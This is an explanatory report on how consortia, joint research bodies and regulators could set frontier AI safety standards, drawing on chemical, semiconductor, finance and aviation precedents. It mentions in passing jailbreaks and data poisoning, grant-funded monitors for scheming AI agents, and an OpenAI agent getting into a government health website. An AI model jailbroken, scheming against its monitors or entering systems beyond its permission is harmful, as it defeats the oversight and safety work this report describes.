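# Industry consortia and joint research bodies setting safety standards for frontier AI

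## What joint safety bodies are and the case for them in frontier AI

A joint safety body is an organisation that competing companies set up, sometimes together with a government, to study the hazards of their products and agree on rules for making them safely. Boiler makers, nuclear operators, chemical firms and carmakers have all formed such bodies, often after a run of accidents. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to do the same. Whether this can work for AI depends on whether a joint body can find the causes of failures and write useful standards while nobody yet understands how the technology fails, and on how rivalry between members affects that work.

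"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, but definitions of a frontier model differ. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of those companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that this definition is deliberately broader than the current state of the art so that more firms can contribute. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) instead applies the term to "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A new model that only matches last year's best but can help with a cyberattack is frontier under this definition but not under the Forum's.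 Any body that writes rules for frontier models has to choose a definition first, because it determines which developers must follow them.

### Four kinds of body

A consortium is a body that otherwise independent, often competing, organisations form and fund for a shared purpose. In a trade consortium, companies fund the body and vote on its decisions, and the body issues advice. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, gets its money from members' fees, and its board consists of members' representatives. It falls under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations, although it does not lobby. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a firm that wants to join must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for handling them, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of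 funding. Members can ignore the Forum's reports on good practice without penalty.

A joint research body carries out or funds research and shares the results. Its funders need not control its decisions. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's carmakers, in shares that its *HEI Sponsors* describes as balanced. These are the two parties most likely to dispute a finding about exhaust fumes. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board, and after that the sponsors have no veto over appointments. The board names one committee to choose the research and another to review every result, and the institute publishes all results, including negative ones. It takes no position on policy, and its findings are not binding, though a regulator may base a rule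 on them.

Formal standards organisations turn technical agreement into a written document by a fixed procedure. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization, or ISO. Its members are the national standards bodies of 173 countries, not companies. They pay subscriptions in proportion to their countries' income and trade, and ISO also sells the documents. The voting rules that ISO publishes are strict:

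- To open a project, a simple majority of the participating members of a technical committee must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts.
- To adopt the final text, two-thirds of the committee's participating members must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may go against it.

Companies have no vote at any stage, but they can influence a standard by sending experts to help draft it. Experts often do this work at their own expense, and a company with a stake in the text can afford to fund some. An ISO standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it.

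Formal standards work on frontier AI has only just started. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announced a project to write a framework for managing risks specific to frontier AI, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) quotes the Forum's director in support. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with standards experts, however, recommends that formal standards organisations keep to well-established questions and not try to standardise the frontier itself. It finds that these organisations have good process and broad representation but struggle with the speed and complexity of the technology.

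The fourth kind, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,250 US brokerage firms. Member firms pay most of its costs and hold seats on its board, but according to FINRA (2024), the majority of seats go to public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer. FINRA's rules are binding. It examines firms, orders them to repay investors they have harmed, and can bar them from membership. FINRA says these powers come from a responsibility it has under federal law. An SRO's supervisor is the government agency that can approve, change or overrule what it does. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews and approves its rules, generally after public comment. An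 SRO without a supervisor would need another source of authority, such as contracts with its members.

These categories overlap, since a trade consortium can pay for research and an SRO can adopt a formal standard as its rule. The differences still matter legally. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2019 text), a US antitrust statute, excludes participating companies from its definition of a "standards development organization."

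### Failure modes, and why AI's are hard to know

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail, with its causes and conditions. For example, the steel spring that lifts a garage door can snap under a load it has carried every day for years. Each opening and closing strains the steel a little. A crack starts at a rust pit or a scratch and grows with every cycle until the remaining metal cannot hold. Engineers call this fatigue, and they guard against it by counting the cycles, keeping rust off the spring, and replacing it before its rated life runs out. Someone unaware of fatigue might write a sensible-looking standard that requires only that the spring hold the weight of the door, and a spring one day from breaking would meet it.

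A frontier AI model's behaviour comes out of a training process, which the developer sets up to adjust billions of numbers (the model's parameters) step by step until the outputs score better on the examples and tasks supplied. A manufacturer designing a spring, by contrast, chooses the steel, the thickness and the number of coils, knowing what effect each choice will have. An AI developer can inspect every parameter and still be unable to say which ones produce most of the model's behaviours or what inputs would trigger them. When a fault turns up, more training often makes it go away, but it is much harder to tell whether the training removed the cause or only taught the model to handle the cases that somebody thought to test.

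Frontier AI models also change faster than evidence about them can accumulate. Engineers can use decades of spring failures to judge the next spring because the steel has stayed much the same. AI developers, however, replace their leading models every few months, often with new training methods and new abilities, such as running programs or acting on websites without a person approving each step. Some weaknesses persist from one model to the next, but others disappear and the new abilities bring new ones, so a careful record of one model's failures may be a poor guide to its successor.

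A good theory would make up for the short record. Engineers can estimate how many cycles a new spring will last before anyone has built it. AI researchers have formulas that predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as they add data and computing power. But average error is a poor guide to particular cases, and no accepted theory predicts which abilities or faults a new model will have, or under what conditions a fault will appear. Developers instead rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation can reveal a failure, but a clean result is weaker evidence, because the model may still fail later or under conditions that weren't tested.

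### The bodies that exist

Only some of the organisations now working on frontier AI safety are joint bodies in the strict sense. The others include two government institutes and an independent non-profit, but all three either test the companies' models or supply methods that a joint standard would need.

| Body | Founded | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Trade consortium of frontier AI companies; shares information and describes good practice |
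| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute; present name since 2025 | Office in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models; a consortium of companies, universities and other groups has worked alongside it since 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; present name since 2025 | British government body that tests models and carries out and funds safety research |
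| METR | 2022, as ARC Evals; independent since 2023 | Non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews companies' safety claims |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not yet launched in early December 2026 | SRO that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan, with FINRA as the model |

The Forum's membership is unclear. In mid-2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but in August 2026 Frontier Model Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* showed only the four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the planned Standards Authority as a body without government oversight.

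Six companies have also made shared commitments without a joint body to administer them. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight and regular meetings on standards. The accord imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a December meeting the signatories accepted deadlines of the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls.

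### The case for a joint body, in five premises

One argument for joint safety bodies is that the companies have the models, the records of how they trained them and most of the people who understand either. Brundage and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Yet each company sees mainly its own failures, so it may dismiss as a fluke a rare failure that other laboratories have also had. Funding is another reason to involve the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style testing body in July 2026 and wrote that industry would probably have to supply most of the funds, to attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. A common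 standard could also protect a careful company from losing business to a careless one.

The case for a joint body that investigates failures and sets standards is reasonable, but it depends on roughly five assumptions.

1. **Rivals will put real knowledge into the pool.** That means the things a company would rather keep to itself, such as failed safety tests and near misses. Material already fit for a press release adds nothing.
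2. **Joint investigators can find a cause that nobody yet understands.** Shared reports may show that a failure recurs. Explaining why it occurs takes a root-cause investigation, and for an AI model that may require access to the model itself and the computing power to recreate the conditions.
3. **Engineers can write a useful standard before the theory exists.** An outsider has to be able to check a product or practice against it, and meeting it has to lower the risk, even if no one can yet say exactly how.
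4. **Members will keep to the standard.** They have to do so when a competitor is about to release first and when a breach would probably go unnoticed. The temptation is free riding, where a firm enjoys the industry's good name and leaves the cost of earning it to the others.
5. **Members will not turn the body to their own advantage.** The word for this is capture. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

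More modest bodies can work when fewer of the premises hold. A club that only passes on warnings needs little more than candid members. A standard based on a rule of thumb that happens to work may do some good even if no one has found the underlying cause. But a body can also do harm when some premises hold and others fail. If companies strictly comply with rules that the largest members wrote to suit themselves, the industry could be worse off than with no rules at all.

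### The alternative: direct regulation

The alternative is for government to set and enforce the standards itself. A legislature or agency writes binding requirements, its own examiners check that companies meet them, and it punishes those that don't. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), proposes this for frontier AI. Under its plan, accredited private verifiers would come in only later, once their market could resist capture, and the state would always make the final ruling on compliance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, modeled on the US aviation regulator. In November 2026 the Australian government announced mandatory protections and a new regulator to enforce them, on the same day that it published the recommendations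 of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan still lacks a starting date and a threshold for which companies it covers.

A regulator with legal powers can demand incident reports that rival companies might never volunteer, and it can fine companies that break the rules. Like any other rule-maker, though, it can be captured by the industry it oversees. If nobody knows why a model fails, government inspectors don't know either, and their legal powers don't help them choose the right test.

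## What competing firms will research together

Companies that would never show each other an accident report may still fund research together, because they can agree beforehand on what to study and what to leave out. They do it mainly to save money. If five companies each need to know how fast a boiling liquid flows through a pipe, one shared laboratory could do the work for a fifth of what each would pay to do it alone. But companies also use research to get ahead of each other. A finding that lets one of the five make a purer product is worth much less to it once the other four have it. Companies tend to do such work privately, so joint programmes move towards precompetitive research, which is useful to all firms in an industry and gives none an advantage over the others.

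The way a consortium sets its members' contributions can also affect how much useful research it produces. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, review economists' models of firms that do all their research in a joint venture and share the results. If the firms commit to amounts that maximise their combined profit, they get more useful research than under any other arrangement in the models. They get the least when each firm picks its own contribution, less than if each had worked alone, because every firm hopes the others will pay. Real consortia are more complicated (the models generally assume that every firm joins, for example), but these results are a reason to look at who sets the dues.

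### Vents for runaway reactions

Many industrial reactions give off heat, which speeds up the reaction. If the cooling fails, the temperature can climb faster and faster until the vessel bursts. Engineers call this a runaway reaction. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *DIERS methods* explains that the equipment generally cannot withstand the pressure a runaway produces, so chemical plants use emergency vents. In the 1970s, engineers had no reliable way to calculate how large a vent needed to be.

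The usual calculation assumed that only gas or vapour would come out. But when a vent opens on a hot liquid, the pressure drops and the liquid can boil all the way through, like shaken soda water when the cap comes off. The contents swell, and if they reach the vent, a froth of liquid and vapour escapes. Froth is much denser than vapour, so less volume gets through the same opening each second, and the liquid that escapes has not used up heat by evaporating. So a vent large enough for vapour alone can be several times too small for froth.

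In 1976, 29 companies formed the Design Institute for Emergency Relief Systems (DIERS) under the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). According to AIChE's *About DIERS*, the project spent $1.6 million, or about $55,000 per company. It funded research into when the contents of a vessel will reach the vent as froth and how the mixture then flows.

The contractors, chiefly the engineering firm Fauske & Associates, emptied vessels through vents and measured what came out. The vessels ranged from a few tens of litres to about 2,000 litres. Some held liquids that only boiled, and others held runaway reactions, such as the polymerisation of styrene. The contractors also built a small calorimeter with a test cell of about a tenth of a litre. Its walls were very thin, because thick walls absorb heat and make a dangerous reaction look milder than it would be in a full-size reactor.

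The design method that came out of this work goes roughly as follows:

1. Let a small sample run away in the calorimeter and record how fast its temperature and pressure rise.
2. Check whether boiling will hold the temperature down once the vent opens, or whether the reaction makes a gas that keeps coming regardless.
3. Estimate whether the contents will swell as far as the vent.
4. Calculate how many kilograms per second must leave to keep the pressure below the vessel's limit, and how many kilograms per second would pass through one square metre of opening.
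5. Divide the first rate by the second to get the area of the vent.

This suited rivals because each company tests its own mixture in its own laboratory and can use the shared method without revealing the recipe. According to a timeline by Ben Doup, the group's programme chair, the project ended in 1984 and the members released the results publicly in 1985 and 1986. DIERS then became a users' group that more than 200 companies eventually asked to join. AIChE's *Emergency Relief System Design Using DIERS Technology* (1993), the project manual, notes that the US workplace safety regulator has recognised the DIERS publications on two-phase flow as examples of good engineering practice.

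DIERS shows that competitors will fund research into a hazard that none of them understands and share the results freely. But the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The members sold chemicals rather than vents, the physics was the same in every plant, and they could get their answer from experiments on ordinary materials without disclosing their own accident records.

### SEMATECH

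Semiconductor makers had more to hide from each other. In 1987, as Japanese producers gained market share, American chipmakers including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments formed SEMATECH (for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to improve how they made chips. It soon had 14 members. The US Defense Department paid just under half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent engineers. About 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months.

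Sematech's members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, beginning with ways to etch ever thinner lines onto silicon. But a chipmaker's process largely determines how many working chips it gets from each wafer, and the members were reluctant to bring their best processes into a facility they shared with competitors' engineers. Irwin and Klenow's companion article, *Sematech* (1996), estimates that most production knowledge stays inside the firm that gains it, although a significant fraction leaks out to others.

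From about 1990, SEMATECH shifted its spending towards the suppliers of chip-making equipment. In 1991 it put about $130 million of its $233 million budget into projects with them, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Every member needed better machines and could help pay for them without revealing how it would use them. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing processes for more advanced chips to giving money to equipment companies.

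SEMATECH also found it hard to limit the benefits to its members. At first, equipment makers that developed machines with its help had to wait a year before selling them to non-members. Non-members and the equipment makers both objected, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept a right to buy first, which put them six to nine months ahead.

Irwin and Klenow studied whether SEMATECH membership made firms spend more or less on research. More spending would suggest that the consortium had committed its members to work that benefits the whole industry, which each firm is tempted to leave to the others. Less spending would suggest that members were saving money by avoiding duplicated work. The study covered 71 firms between 1970 and 1993, six of them SEMATECH members, and controlled for each firm's usual research level, its age and industry-wide swings. Members' research spending,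 including dues, was lower by about 1.4% of sales, or some $300 million a year, which suggests that they mostly saved on duplicated work.

The model behind the study is short:

*effective research = own research + θ × (1 + λ) × all members' dues*

Here θ is how useful a dollar of shared research is to a firm, compared with a dollar of its own, and λ is the public subsidy for each dollar of dues. Suppose that 14 members contribute equally and the government matches them dollar for dollar. Each dollar a firm contributes is then joined by 27 from other members and the government, so joining is worthwhile if the shared research is at least 1/28, or about 4%, as useful to the firm as its own. A long membership list is therefore weak evidence that firms are pooling anything valuable. If four frontier AI companies formed a pool without a subsidy, the shared research would have to be at least a quarter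 as useful to each company as its own.

The $300 million figure is doubtful. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found that one of the main estimates, a fall of about one percentage point, was 100 times too large. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. With more companies and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang still found signs of a modest fall, but the margins of error were so wide that they have reservations about the result. They also point out that a fall in spending doesn't show what the firms were doing together, since shared work can replace some in-house projects and make others worth starting. They are sure, however, that many members found SEMATECH worth the money, because the members kept paying after the public subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

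If joint research did save money, chipmakers got the same knowledge for less. In safety research, the saving would also have a drawback. When two laboratories run the same experiment, the second checks the first's results, and a joint programme that pays for the experiment only once loses that check.

### What AI developers and governments have pooled

The largest AI counterpart, by membership, is the consortium that the US government formed around its AI Safety Institute. The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The first members that NIST (2024) announced included Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but also Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. The consortium began with about 200 members and grew to more than 280. It is hard to say what they did because, according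 to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. One known product is a set of taxonomies of the tools AI agents use, which NIST wrote with the consortium's help. One taxonomy sorts tools by whether an agent can only read or also change things, and by whether the agent works in a trusted environment.

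The institute around which the consortium had formed became CAISI in June 2025, when, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it. By November 2026, after a presidential order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still tests models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing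 its research, though later that month NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) put a draft CAISSI document out for public comment.

The consortium has restarted with different aims. On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name, invited new members and announced six task groups, mostly on measurement and documentation. One is a revived group on chemical and biological security. The new goals include promoting the use of American AI. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said work would resume in earnest in August 2026. By October the consortium had a Task Group 8 on what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. That month, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Consortium members had commented on the draft, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response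 Practices*. Outsiders may struggle to judge the consortium's work, because members can describe it publicly only in one approved paragraph and must clear opinion articles with NIST.

Governments have pooled their testing methods more openly. The international network of government AI institutes began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has run three joint testing exercises, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which tested how well two open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) followed safety rules in ten languages.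 The effectiveness of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated graders were less reliable in some languages than in others.

In the International Network's third joint testing exercise, the institutes tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaking sensitive information (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participants, not including the United States.

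This network has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which is for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose a test that fits the question, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and find bugs. Companies can easily accept this guidance because none of it requires them to say how they trained a model.

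AI companies have put some of their own money into shared research through the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic funders, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the total as more than $10 million. That total covers the fund's whole life, whereas SEMATECH spent about 20 times as much every year. An independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund and announced a first round of grants in April 2024. When Meridian said in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is the companies' own trade body, took over the fund.

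In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had shared more than $5 million. Most of the projects produce tests or monitoring tools. Apollo Research received money for monitors that look for scheming by AI agents, SecureBio for tests of whether agents can carry out steps towards large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois for evaluations of agents' cybersecurity risks. The fund had earlier supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which addresses whether a model could help somebody do dangerous work with viruses, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

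These grants resemble SEMATECH's work in its later years. Independent evaluators are in roughly the same position as the equipment makers were, because they supply something every developer needs, and a developer can help pay for a better test without showing its rivals how it builds models. The funding arrangement is the weak point. SEMATECH's members owed a fixed share of sales, but the AI Safety Fund has no comparable formula, and voluntary contributions produced the least research in the economists' models.

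In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and reported that two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more likely than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse. It found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, behaved as well as Claude or better on most tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to test whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and got more wrong.

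OpenAI and Anthropic each learned how their models performed on tests they had not written, which they could not have learned from their own testing. They revealed few secrets, since the models were already on sale and neither side handed over training data or records. They remained competitors. In late July, about a month before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing.

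### Is safety research precompetitive?

Competing firms seem able to share a good deal of safety research. Hardly anyone chooses a model because it is worse at helping to make a biological weapon, so a company loses few customers by sharing the test that measures this. A disaster at one developer would also hurt the others, through public anger and new laws. The Frontier Model Forum's members have found plenty they can agree to publish, and its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects from biological risk to monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer.

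A more recent example is a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* has assessors score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and discover. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the first version, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. A company can use the scale without telling the others which jailbreaks work on its models; the Forum has a separate agreement for sharing such information.

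The opposing view is that safety methods often make products better, and the best evidence comes from joint research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. The safety problem they were working on was how to get a machine to pursue a goal that nobody can write down exactly. Five years later OpenAI used a version of the method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also used the same family of methods to train ChatGPT.

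Other safety work has similar commercial value. A model that makes up fewer facts is safer and easier to sell to a law firm. A company that can reliably monitor its agents can let them do longer and more valuable jobs. Developers have good reason to keep such methods to themselves, even if they all want the whole industry to be safe.

Both answers are right about different research, and what firms consider precompetitive changes over time. Training on human judgements looked precompetitive in 2017, when no one had a chatbot to sell, but by 2022 it was a product advantage. Tests, vocabularies and rating scales are likely to remain shareable, and nearly everything AI developers have pooled so far is of this kind. It is harder to tell whether firms will share research into why a model fails, because that research may need the training data, intermediate versions of the model and a record of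 what the developer changed during development. These are a frontier AI company's closest equivalent to the processes that chipmakers would not share in Austin.

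## Sharing incident reports and vulnerabilities among competitors

A company that tells competitors how its product failed may lose customers, face a lawsuit or draw a regulator's attention, whereas a company that helps pay for a shared test risks only its money. A joint safety body still needs failure reports, because a malfunction that looks isolated to one company may have already happened at several others, and nobody can know that until the companies share their reports.

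Companies have mostly sensible reasons for not sharing reports of their failures. A written report can be used in court as proof that the company knew about a fault before it hurt someone. A competitor's sales staff may tell customers about the failure, and its engineers may work out from the details how the product works. Once the company has fixed its own product, the warning mainly helps its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists similar concerns for AI developers (regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability) and adds that unclear law makes sharing even harder.

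A 1974 crash showed the aviation industry the danger of airlines not sharing incident reports with one another. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, took an approach clearance as permission to descend at once and narrowly missed a ridge. The crew reported the incident, but United warned only its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

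### Making it safe to report

After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own mistakes and promised them some protection. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports.

People who report aviation incidents to NASA give their names and phone numbers in case an analyst needs to call. On the original paper form, these details are on a strip that NASA cuts off, stamps with the date and mails back. NASA also removes anything else in the report that could identify the writer. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, the pilot can use the strip to prove that he or she reported it. The FAA will then normally waive a fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and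 accidents don't qualify, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

The immunity probably matters most, because it gives a pilot a selfish reason to write in. Anonymity only removes a reason not to.

Airlines later built similar protections into their own programmes. In one type, a panel from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each crew member's report, and the FAA normally takes no enforcement action over a report the panel accepts. In another, the airline searches recorder data from ordinary flights for risky flying. A 2001 rule stops the FAA from using that data to punish the airline or its crew, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A 1996 law also lets the agency withhold voluntary safety reports from the public.

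### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team and ASIAS

Even a good internal programme covers only an airline's own flights. A hazard that causes one frightening landing a year at each of 20 airlines can look like bad luck to all of them.

In February 1997 a White House commission called on government and industry to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which formed that year, adopted the target. Its members include the FAA, NASA, airlines, aircraft and engine makers, and pilots' unions, and it has one chair from government and one from industry. CAST cannot make rules, so it has to persuade its members to act.

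At first the team worked from accident reports. A group of specialists took one class of accident, such as flying a sound aircraft into the ground, and broke each crash into a chain of events. They asked what could have broken the chain at each point, and scored each remedy by how many of the crashes it would probably have prevented. Another group weighed cost, technical difficulty and time, then drafted a plan that assigned jobs to specific organisations. For example, airlines might have to retrain crews while the FAA redrew a procedure. A third group checked whether the members had done the work and whether the risk had fallen.

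As accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer of them to learn from. In 2007 the FAA and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which pools records of ordinary flights. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data. More than 40 airlines eventually joined, and they operate nearly all US airline flights. They contribute flight recorder data and crew reports, which MITRE combines with radar tracks, weather records and other sources. A board from government and industry oversees what the analysts may study. An airline can compare itself with the industry, but it cannot look up a competitor's data.

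One early study examined cockpit alarms that warn of rising ground. A single airline might get an occasional alarm over the hills of northern California and dismiss it as false. In the pooled records, the alarms clustered at particular places, including some where controllers' minimum altitudes brought airliners close to high terrain. The remedies included an FAA review of those altitudes and better alarm software. MITRE could then keep counting alarms at the same places to see whether the changes had worked.

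The FAA reports that the fatality risk on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Fatality risk is the number of crashes per flight, with each crash weighted by the share of people on board who died, so it differs slightly from the accident rate the commission had in mind. CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk by 2025.

Nobody can say how much of the 83% fall CAST caused. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. The improved ground alarm, one of the most effective remedies in CAST's plan, was on sale before the plan existed, and the FAA made it compulsory in a 2000 rule. Accident rates also fell in much of the rest of the world. Fatal crashes were so rare that a single one could shift the figure noticeably, and a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. CAST's estimates of what each remedy achieved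 rest on specialists' judgements about old accidents, which are useful for setting priorities but are not measurements. Very little of the fall can be due to ASIAS, which began only about a year before the end of the period. It seems fair to credit CAST with getting competitors to agree on which dangers to tackle first and to adopt many remedies without waiting for a rule.

Somebody also has to act on pooled records. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Government investigators then searched existing records and found that, in just over three years, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

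### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

The Frontier Model Forum runs the one comparable channel among AI developers. The Forum does not lobby, but four of the six board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* head policy or public affairs work at their companies. When its four founders announced it in July 2023, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026, according to its executive director in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI and all the smaller developers are not members.

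The Forum had already helped members warn each other informally, for example by alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. In March 2025, after about a year of work by the companies' experts and lawyers, all the members signed a formal agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits sharing to member firms and to three kinds of information:

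- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (slipping corrupted examples into the training data).
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

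The agreement is voluntary, so a member can keep a failure to itself. It excludes more general AI problems that other channels can handle. A company may use a rival's report to improve its own safeguards, monitoring or tests, or to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not simply to build a better product. The Forum's restriction resembles aviation's ban on punitive use, but it protects the reporting company from competitors and cannot protect it from a regulator or a court.

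By February 2026 the members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both ask. The Forum next planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it said that the first year of sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. It has not published the number of reports, the names of the companies that made them or an example of a flaw fixed as a result. The members clearly share some information, but outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the failures they would most like to hide.

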